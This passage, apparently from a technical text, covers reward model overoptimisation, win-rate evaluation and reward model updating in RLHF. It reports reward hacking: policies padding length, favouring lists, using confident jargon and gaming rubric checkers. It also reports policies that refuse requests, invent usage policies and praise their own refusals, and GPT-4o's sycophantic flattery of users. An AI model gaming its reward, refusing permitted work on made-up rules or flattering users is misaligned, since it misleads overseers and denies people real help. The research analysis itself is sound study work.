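Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that every member of their ensembles rewarded. About 8% of the responses in their dialogue data were lists, but roughly half of the policy's responses were lists after it trained on the ensemble or on any of three of its members. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably gave the policy fewer facts to get wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that would result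 from training on the members' average score, so adding members doesn't remove any bias in that average.

Growing disagreement between reward models is a useful warning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of a policy's responses diverged as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. But some of that divergence can happen without any new errors, because the responses also grow more alike. In the heat pump example, halving the spread of quality lowers the correlation between the two reward models' scores from 0.75 to 0.6.

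An ensemble can also serve as the training reward, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that this usually produced better policies than training on a single member. But the policy can then exploit errors that its members share, so their agreement is no longer an independent test. The developer needs to keep at least one evaluator out of training, preferably one with a different base model and different preference data.

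### Why averages agree when the top responses differ

In the best-of-64 experiment, reward models from different pretrained copies than the selecting model measured about three quarters of the gain that the selecting model did. Two reward models gave the same summary the top score 26% of the time when they came from different pretrained copies and 43% of the time when they came from the same one. Chance would give under 2%, so the reward models clearly had something in common, but they usually ranked different summaries first.

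Both results follow from the same correlation. Suppose two reward models' scores have a correlation of 0.75 and a policy writes 64 responses. The response that the first reward model scores highest is about 2.3 standard deviations above average on that model's scale, and about 1.8 above average on the second's. That is still a high score, so the averages look alike. But two or three of the other 63 responses would typically score above 1.8 on the second scale by chance, so the two models often give their highest scores to different responses. Small score differences among the few best responses determine which one ranks first, so errors matter most there.

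This matters for iterative DPO because the chosen response usually comes from the top of the ranking. Two reward models can give nearly the same reward curve and still produce very different preference pairs. An average reward can also hide a group of bad responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that a reward model can have high accuracy on held-out preferences and still fail consistently on one kind of prompt. It recommends inspecting the responses with the most extreme rewards.

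### Gold rewards and answer keys

Gao and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model both to label the training data and to score the results, so they could see quality peak and then fall. This setup avoids the problem of errors shared between reward models because the gold scores define true quality. Such simulations show what overoptimisation looks like, but they count the gold model's mistakes as correct, and developers have no such curve for real human preferences.

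Recent experiments show the same divergence with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies to satisfy written grading criteria for medical answers and measured the gold score on a separate, harder set of health questions. The training and gold scores both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the training score kept rising, to 72%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent's reward for behaviour that looked good kept rising between steps 500 and 1,000, while the share of questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

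The measure used as ground truth has to cover whatever training might damage. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, note that a reward for correct text in a generated image does not measure the rest of the image. Even a perfectly accurate text checker would therefore miss damage outside the text.

Even a small set of questions with known answers can reveal a problem early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward that turned out to favour citations, legal jargon and confident wording. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01 nats, so a limit on it would not have revealed the problem.

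A fall of 17 points on 84 questions is only slightly larger than chance could produce, if the measurements are treated as independent samples. The results at the end of the run were conclusive. On 320 questions that the model answered before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

### A check for every round

Advice, essays and conversation have no answer key, and the closest substitute is a fresh set of human judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments and calibration checks. In iterative training, a developer can run the same evaluation every round at modest cost.

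Before each update, the developer draws about 400 prompts that the policy hasn't trained on and samples two responses to each from the current policy. People choose the better response without seeing the scores, with the two responses in random order. If the reward model's on-policy accuracy on $n$ pairs is $a$, the 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about 4 points. If the developer labels 400 new pairs in the next round, the difference between the two rounds has a margin of about 6 points, so a fall from 75% to 71% could be chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

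The same 400 labels can show where the errors are. Here is an invented example, in which the expected agreement comes from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the score gaps:

| Pairs | Number | Expected agreement | Observed agreement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 80% | 75% | ±4 |
| Score gap near 0.5 | 160 | 62% | 61% | ±8 |
| Score gap near 2 | 160 | 88% | 79% | ±6 |
| Score gap near 4 | 80 | 98% | 94% | ±5 |
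| People preferred the longer response | 240 | – | 88% | ±4 |
| People preferred the shorter response | 160 | – | 56% | ±8 |

The reward model is overconfident at medium gaps, but agreement still rises with the gap, which is reassuring. If agreement were lower for the pairs with the largest gaps than for those with medium gaps, the policy would probably have learned to produce responses that the reward model badly overrates, because normally distributed random error can't cause such a drop.

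The rows on length show a more serious problem. When people prefer the shorter response, the reward model's accuracy is little better than chance. Across all 400 pairs, the model scores the longer response higher 71% of the time, while people prefer the longer one 60% of the time. Random error would move its figure from 60% towards 50%, so 71% suggests a length bias. A developer can make the same comparison for lists, apologies or any other feature that has become more common since the last round.

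A reward model's accuracy on random pairs usually understates its accuracy on the best-against-worst pairs used in training, so a developer who wants to know how many training labels are wrong has to sample some of those pairs too and report accuracy on them separately. Human disagreement also limits measured accuracy. If individual annotators side with the majority 80% of the time, a reward model that always agrees with the majority will score only about 80% against labels from single annotators. Having a second person judge 100 of the pairs shows how much disagreement to expect.

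## What win rates show

A developer who can't pay for fresh human judgments every round usually reports a win rate, which compares the policy's responses directly with another model's. The figure depends on the policy, but also on the prompts, the comparison model, the judge and the rule that turns verdicts into a percentage.

### How a win rate is made

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval 2 computes win rates. The policy and a comparison model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 prompts typical of what people asked an early chatbot demo. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the policy's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a policy identical to the comparison model would get 50%.

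Averaging the judge's preference probabilities handles ties automatically, because two equally good answers add about half a win. Judges that only report a win, tie or loss need a separate rule for counting ties. If a policy wins 40 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 30, its win rate is 55% when a tie counts as half a win, 57% when the developer drops ties, and 40% when only outright wins count.

Randomising the order of answers keeps a judge's position bias from favouring either policy, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Suppose the judge picks the first answer regardless of content in a fifth of comparisons. Each policy wins half of those on average, so a policy that would otherwise win 60% of comparisons wins 58%. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measured how much judges' preferences between two stories depended on the display order. When the question was which story was "more creative",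 the disagreement between the two orders was 0.15 for a base OLMo-2 model and 0.37 for the fully trained version, which also favoured longer stories more strongly. Another judge, trained with DPO, chose scrambled text as more creative 60% of the time.

Whether two policies have different win rates can depend on the model they are compared against. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and with GRPO, using the same reward model. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the two policies had almost the same length-corrected win rate, 15.2% and 15.1%. Against the supervised fine-tuned model both started from, PPO's win rate was 66.3% and GRPO's was 72.7%.

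Win rates also depend on the judge. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged its own answers. All three judges ranked the five models that Dubois and colleagues compared in the same order, so the ranking was much more stable than the percentages.

### Length control

Dubois and colleagues told one model to be concise and then to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

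$$P(\text{policy wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\big(\Delta/s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's overall strength relative to the comparison model, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The weight $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The last term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the comparison model. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

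Suppose $\theta$ is −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.6, the policy's answers are all longer than the comparison model's by one standard deviation, and the prompts are equally hard. The judge prefers the policy 56% of the time, but only because its answers are longer. The length-controlled win rate is 45%.

With the length correction, win rates for the model that Dubois and colleagues told to be concise or detailed ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Several open models trained on preferences fell on the leaderboard. The win rate of one that combined DPO with best-of-16 selection fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while that of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues think the open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias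 toward longer answers.

AlpacaEval's length correction works only if some of a policy's answers are longer than the comparison model's and some are shorter. If nearly all are much longer, the length term is almost constant, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the policy's quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this doubt about one of its own policies, whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem, which is likely in iterative training without a length penalty because answers can grow in every round.

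A developer can also exploit the correction to inflate a model's win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's weaker answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributed their poor quality to their short length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the original rate.

### How large a difference has to be

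If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, the margin of error has the same formula as for on-policy accuracy. With 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.7 points at a win rate of 40% and 1.8 at 50%, so the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. The margin is somewhat smaller if the win rate averages probabilities instead of counting wins. Xiao and colleagues' best policy leads an earlier DPO result by one point, which is well within this margin.

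Two checkpoints usually answer the same prompts, and comparing them prompt by prompt is more precise than comparing two percentages. Suppose the old checkpoint wins 338 of 805 prompts (42.0%) and the new one 368 (45.7%). Treated as separate samples, the difference of 3.7 points has a margin of 4.8, so it could easily be chance. But many prompts are easy or hard for both checkpoints and say nothing about which is better. If 110 prompts changed from a loss to a win and 80 from a win to a loss, the standard error of the difference is

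$$\frac{1}{805}\sqrt{110 + 80 - \frac{(110-80)^2}{805}} = 1.7 \text{ points}$$

The margin is now 3.3 points, and the improvement is just large enough to stand out.

Progress is hard to see in win rates against a model far stronger than the policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a checkpoint that raises the win rate from 10% to 12% would beat its predecessor 55% of the time in a direct comparison. With 805 prompts, that improvement is detectable in the direct comparison but not by comparing the two win rates as separate samples.

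These margins reflect only the variation from the choice of prompts. A second training run with a different random seed could produce a different policy, and few papers in this literature train enough policies to measure how much they vary between runs.

### When the judge shares the reward model's tastes

More prompts reduce random error but leave the judge's bias untouched. In the heat pump example with a length bias, 100 extra words raise the score as much as one standard deviation of quality. Take three policies that training has changed in different ways, and compare each with the starting policy, using one judge that scores only quality and another that has the reward model's taste for length:

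| Change in quality | Change in length | Win rate, judge scores quality only | Win rate, judge shares the length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +50 words | 64% | 69% |
| 0 | +100 words | 50% | 69% |
| −0.2 | +120 words | 44% | 69% |

Win rates from the second judge don't distinguish a better policy from a worse one that has learned to write longer responses. Controlling for length would help with this bias, but not with biases that nobody has identified.

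In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on its scores. Some of these smaller judges scored responses immediately, and others reasoned first. Both kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well, but they trained very different policies. Policies trained with the immediate judges earned rising training rewards, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Those trained with the reasoning judges also scored high with the gold judge, including on held-out prompts.

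The policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then add an assessment of their own refusal as appropriate. GPT-4.1 also rated these responses highly, although it had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, it gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put the policy ahead of much stronger models. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the training judges' instructions to discourage such tricks. Using a judge from another developer did not reveal the problem, but reading a few of the responses would have.

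The judge's instructions also affect the win rate. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Even with a strong model as checker, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges who simply compared the answers preferred the original model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the second group preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy covered more points but was less accurate, less relevant and less concise. The criteria rewarded coverage and omitted many of these faults.

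*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a broader set of checks for a policy that writes stories. Three language models from different developers and three professional annotators judged it. Each annotator made 500 comparisons in random order, and together they preferred the trained policy's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so their preference was unlikely to be mostly noise.

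### When the win rate falls

A falling win rate alongside a rising training reward is the usual sign of overoptimisation. Wang and Xiong looked for it by running GRPO for two passes over their data instead of one and testing the policies at intervals with GPT-4o as judge. The win rates of plain GRPO and GRPO with a length penalty declined after step 52. A third GRPO run with the same reward model kept its win rate. It used a lower learning rate, a KL penalty five times as strong and a lower sampling temperature, so the decline depended on the training settings as well as the reward model.

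AutoRule, the paper's own method, adds a second reward for following 25 rules. A language model extracted these rules from explanations of why one response was better than another. In the AutoRule run, the win rate also stayed high while the rule scores kept rising.

Wang and Xiong interpret the decline of the other two runs as exploitation of the reward model, which is plausible, but they don't show those runs' training rewards. The win rates also came from only 128 prompts, so a win rate of 75% has a margin of error of 7.5 points. A small decline between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that a run got worse, though a steady decline over many checkpoints is harder to attribute to chance.

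Mahmoud and colleagues give clearer evidence, using a benchmark score instead of a win rate. They trained one medical policy using a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, to check its answers against the criteria. The training reward rose until the end of the run, but the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

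They also traced the cause by measuring, at each checkpoint, the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak checker and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weak checker often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic.

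A score can also fall because the judge penalizes a harmless change, such as a plainer style. *Rubric Dropout* considered this explanation for its falling gold score. It examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited and how the policy's responses had changed. Both suggested that the score fell because the responses used template-like shortcuts, not because the gold judge was biased.

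### Does a plateau show the reward model's limit?

A win rate that stops rising after a few rounds may not mean that the policy has learned all it can from the reward model. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) provide a test in *Sail into the Headwind*. They ran three rounds of iterative DPO and three of their own method, POWER-DL, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an initial length-controlled win rate of 33.4%. For each prompt, they paired the best and worst of five responses. Their description implies that the same reward model, ArmoRM, scored the responses for both methods.

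The three rounds divided one set of prompts between them. Rashidinejad and Tian had also trained both methods on the whole set in a single round, which gives a second comparison:

| Method and benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All prompts in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.0% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| POWER-DL, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.4% | 43.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
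| DPO, Arena-Hard | 31.6% | 37.8% | 38.8% | 38.4% |
| POWER-DL, Arena-Hard | 34.4% | 39.8% | 42.1% | 41.5% |

DPO seems to have levelled off at 42.4% on AlpacaEval 2, but higher win rates were possible with the same reward model. POWER-DL reached 46.6% with it, and DPO itself reached 44.2% in the single round. The single-round DPO policy may have benefited from more passes over the data or better-tuned settings, but these would not have raised it above 42.4% if the reward model had set that limit.

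DPO's third-round gain of 0.2 points equals about two prompts out of 805, so the true change could be a gain of a few points or a small loss. POWER-DL's final lead of 4.2 points would be within the margin of error if the two scores came from separate samples, and Rashidinejad and Tian give no error bars. But the lead appears on both benchmarks and in the single-round results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence for the plateau is less consistent across the benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, DPO gained another point in the third round. XPO, another method in the same experiment, rose by 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 in its third round but fell by 0.6 on Arena-Hard.

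Part of POWER-DL's advantage may come from resisting bad labels, so its advantage also doesn't show that reward model errors were harmless. The method adjusts the labels during training so that pairs with little support in the data soon stop changing the policy. It also drops the reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length, and adds a term that directly raises the probability of chosen responses. A better reward model might have raised both methods' results.

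A developer can test a plateau directly, without inventing a new training method:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the policy that has stopped improving, and let the reward model pick the best.
2. Have people compare each pick with another response drawn at random from the same policy.
3. If the picks clearly win, the reward model can still recognise better responses than the policy usually writes, and the fault lies in the pairs, the optimiser or its settings.
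4. If the picks win only about half the time, have people choose the best of the 16, and let other people compare those choices with random responses. If the human choices win, a better reward model would help. If they don't, the responses are too alike for any labels to teach much, and the developer needs new prompts or more varied sampling.

In the heat pump example with random error, the reward model's picks would win about 83% of the time. Although its errors are large, a policy that had stalled at that point could still learn a lot from it.

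### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the details.

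OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also brought in fresher data and changed how memory was used. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

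Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which measures ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, and later said that decision was wrong.

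The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test resembled a win rate with real people as judges, and it failed as a biased language model judge would have. User approval had become part of the reward, and the test measured it too. People can sincerely prefer a flattering answer when they see it, but a single comparison can't show the harm from months of such answers. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let testers' concerns block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

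### Reading the three curves together

Training reward, held-out reward and win rate are more useful together than separately. In this table, held-out reward means the score from a second reward model on new prompts. The second model has a different base model and different preference data. "Flat" means any change is within the margin of error.

| Training reward | Held-out reward | Win rate | Likely cause | Next test |
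|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Real improvement, or a taste that both reward models and the judge share | Read a sample of responses, have people compare old and new ones, and test separately for flattery and factual errors |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | A gain too small for the prompt set to detect, or an error common to both reward models | Compare the two checkpoints directly on more prompts |
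| Rises | Rises | Falls | An error common to both reward models, or a judge that dislikes a harmless change | Have people judge the prompts that went from a win to a loss |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Falls | Overoptimisation | Return to the checkpoint with the best win rate and measure the reward model's on-policy accuracy |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Rises | A stale second reward model, or a judge with the training reward model's tastes | Have people compare responses on which the second reward model and the judge disagree |
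| Flat | Flat | Flat | Weak optimisation, responses that are too alike, or the reward model's limit | Run the best-of-16 test |

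## Updating the reward model between rounds

When a reward model has become less accurate on the current policy's responses, a developer can update it before the next round. Some methods collect new judgments of those responses from people or a stronger model. Others reuse the old comparisons or the reward model's own scores, which is much cheaper but raises the questions of where new information about human preference could come from and whether the update can correct a systematic error or only make the reward model more confident in it.

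### Four rounds with new comparisons

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated the full cycle on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing methods that learn from human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers fitted a new reward model to the labels and trained a policy on its scores for 6,000 PPO steps. They set the KL penalty very low, so the policy could easily overoptimise. Most versions of the experiment used eight random seeds.

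They varied three parts of the cycle:

| Part of the cycle | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | The latest round's, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or all of them pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling was slightly better than using only the latest |
| Reward used to train the policy | The latest reward model's score, the average or lowest score across all rounds' models, or the score from one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; with larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to pooling |
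| Starting point for the policy | The initial policy, a blend of earlier weights, or the latest policy | The initial policy was most robust, and the latest often failed to recover from overoptimisation |

The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold reward narrowed from round to round when the researchers pooled comparisons and restarted from the initial policy. For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round, whichever options the researchers chose.

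The results help separate the effect of the comparisons' age from the effect of their number, which the D2PO experiments could not fully do. The first round and the "latest only" option both used 1,000 comparisons and started from the initial policy. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. In the fourth round with only the latest comparisons, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The improvement therefore came from using responses by later policies. The "latest only" option had only four seeds, but the difference was large.

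Pooling probably helped for two reasons. By the fourth round it provided 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were close to useless. Pooled data also covers the range of responses that a restarted policy will produce as it trains. A reward model fitted only to the latest responses may correct the newest fault but bring back an older one, which the next policy can then exploit again. The experiment doesn't show how much each reason contributed, so pooling may matter less to a developer who collects 100,000 comparisons per round.

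### When a policy can't recover

Continuing from the latest policy saves computation because the policy keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. But in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. When comparisons were combined in the same way, policies that restarted from the initial model improved every round.

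The researchers attribute the failure to answers becoming less varied after long training, as in the earlier example where nearly all the answers open with a compliment.

Blending was a compromise that started each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. Performance improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but blending couldn't recover runs that had badly overoptimised. An overoptimised policy is therefore not a safe starting point, even with a better reward model.

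### Comparing whole distributions of scores

An average score can hide errors among the highest-scored responses, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with the gold model's, on responses to 2,000 instructions that they had kept out of training. They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then measured the difference with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

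$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are reward model scores, $b$ and $b'$ are gold model scores, and $k$ is a similarity function that is close to 1 for nearby scores and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

In every round, the MMD rose again once the policy began producing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. It rose fastest in the first round. Each new reward model was therefore most reliable near the responses it was trained on and began to go stale as the policy moved away from them.

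The measure ignores which response received which score. If the gold model scores three responses −1, 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, the two distributions are identical and the MMD is zero, even though the reward model orders every pair wrongly. The rescaling also removes any uniform overconfidence, so the measure can't detect it. A developer would still need to measure on-policy accuracy and calibration.

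Repeated updating may not settle on a final reward model. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a *performatively stable* model, which stays the same when you train a policy on it, collect new comparisons, and refit it. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's responses. The size of the policy's change depends heavily on $\beta$. Adding 0.1 to one response's score multiplies its ideal odds over another by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01.

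### Updating after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model and the policy together after every 64 choices. The team, at Google DeepMind, used a Gemma policy with nine billion parameters. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human judge. It drew each label at random according to its predicted probability, so close calls could go either way. Each cycle had four steps:

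1. Sample 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. Send two responses per prompt to the simulated judge. The best version of the method chose the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. It estimated this by adding 100 small scoring networks to the reward model and measuring how much their predictions disagreed.
3. Update the reward model on the 64 choices.
4. Update the policy on the judged pairs and on pairs of high- and low-scored responses. Then do the same for another 64 prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

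Choosing informative pairs in step 2 avoids wasting labels. For a question about a comment's sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the win rate that offline training needed 200,000 to reach. The offline choices all compared responses from the initial policy. The team also projects that a million choices would match a billion offline, a thousandfold reduction. That projection is much less certain than the tenfold reduction because it extends fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 choices in the experiment.

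The tenfold saving comes from several changes together, including fresher responses, more frequent updates and better-chosen pairs. Updating the two models together on randomly chosen pairs also clearly outperformed offline training, though by a smaller margin. The simulated judge also computed the final win rates, so any bias in its preferences counted as quality, as in other gold-reward simulations.

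Asghari and colleagues also tested a periodic version, which resembles the best setup in the four-round simulation. After every 25,600 choices, they fitted a new reward model to all the choices so far and retrained the policy from its initial weights. They report that shorter periods bring larger gains, but each period requires training both models from scratch. Updating the existing weights in small steps avoids this retraining.

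Earlier versions of the joint method improved and then collapsed despite frequent updates. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for every response. The signals for the two responses in a pair would otherwise cancel exactly. The nudge makes training slightly raise the probability of both, which may keep the policy from shifting towards responses that nobody has judged.

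The team tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, but the results were not competitive. One advantage of a reward model is that it generalizes from 64 labels to many more responses, as in step 4.

### New judgments from a stronger model

A developer without human labellers can ask a stronger language model to judge the latest responses. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, did this for mathematics with a seven-billion-parameter policy and a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In each round, the policy answered the training problems, the larger model DeepSeek-V3 judged the steps, and the researchers updated the reward model on those judgments. They then used the reward model's scores to choose DPO pairs for the policy. One round of judgments took about 7,500 queries.

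The policy's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7 to 62.7 after one round, 64.0 after two and 65.8 after three. In each round, the updated reward model was slightly better than the previous round's at choosing among 64 answers from the same policy. This is direct evidence that updating helped, but the experiment had no three-round run with a fixed reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the policy's improvement came from the updates.

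DeepSeek-V3's new judgments can correct a systematic error in the reward model if DeepSeek-V3 doesn't make the same error, but its own errors pass into the reward model. In mathematics, a developer can label pairs by checking the final answer instead of using a reward model. Tu and colleagues also ran six rounds of DPO on pairs labelled this way and got about the same results as several reinforcement learning methods.

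### Reweighting old comparisons

The method of Ackermann and colleagues reweights the old comparisons towards the current policy's responses. If $\pi_1$ wrote the original responses and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, a pair's weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

The method trains the policy for a while, computes these weights, refits the reward model to the weighted comparisons, and then resumes training the policy with the new reward model. With enough data, refitting to the weighted comparisons produces the same reward model as fitting to new comparisons of the current policy's responses.

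"Enough data" is a demanding condition. Suppose the first policy wrote structured plans 5% of the time and the current one writes them 50% of the time, with no other change. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, the weights would be:

| Responses in the pair | Number of pairs | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| One plan | 950 | 5.3 | 50% |
| No plans | 9,025 | 0.28 | 25% |

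Just 25 pairs carry a quarter of the total weight. By a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 10,000 comparisons now have an effective sample size of about 360. Reweighting can't help when the current policy writes something that none of the old responses contain.

Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights almost completely to avoid depending on a handful of pairs. They also tried less flattening. Across four settings, with one seed each, win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% with no consistent trend, compared with 64.4% for ordinary PPO. The full method clearly helped, partly through its moving reference model, but these results don't show that stronger reweighting helps more.

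The method also outperformed ordinary PPO when GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the original comparisons and judged the results, with a win rate of 70.4% compared with 57.0%.

Reweighting can correct a systematic error when the old labels contain evidence against it. Suppose longer answers were better in most of the original comparisons, but people preferred the shorter answer when both were structured plans. A reward model trained without reweighting may learn to reward length in general. Once plans become common in the policy's outputs, reweighting gives more weight to the pairs that contradict this pattern. If the labellers were biased towards length, however, reweighting will preserve their bias.

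The method also needs the probability that the original policy gave to each response, which developers usually don't have for public datasets with responses from many models.

### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

Huang and colleagues propose a method called R2M, which lets the reward model use the policy's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token as it processes text. They found that in the policy's deeper layers, two responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels. Hidden states therefore carry some information about preference. R2M uses them as follows:

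1. Sample a group of responses from the policy and save the hidden states from its last layer.
2. Let the reward model read each response as usual. A small added module combines its internal summary of the response with the policy's hidden states.
3. Score the response from this combination and update the policy on the scores. Early in training, the score depends mostly on the original summary, and the hidden states gradually gain influence.
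4. Compute new hidden states with the updated policy. Pair each prompt's highest-scored response with its lowest and treat the higher-scored one as preferred.
5. Update only the added module and the final scoring layer on these pairs. An extra term in the loss widens the differences between scores within a group.

Updating so little of the reward model keeps the cost low. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, which began at 22.9%:

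| Reward model during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Only the scoring layer updated, on its own labels | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M, with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M, with no reward model updates | 24.4% |

The result with noise suggests that hidden states help, but it overstates their benefit, because noise itself can worsen the scores. The fairer comparison is with the version that updated only the scoring layer, which R2M beat by 3.5 points. The simpler version was also less dependable. On a summarisation task, it lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while R2M raised it to 81.6%.

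The reward model's accuracy on test pairs from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The preference labels in that dataset come from AI feedback, so this accuracy doesn't directly measure agreement with people.

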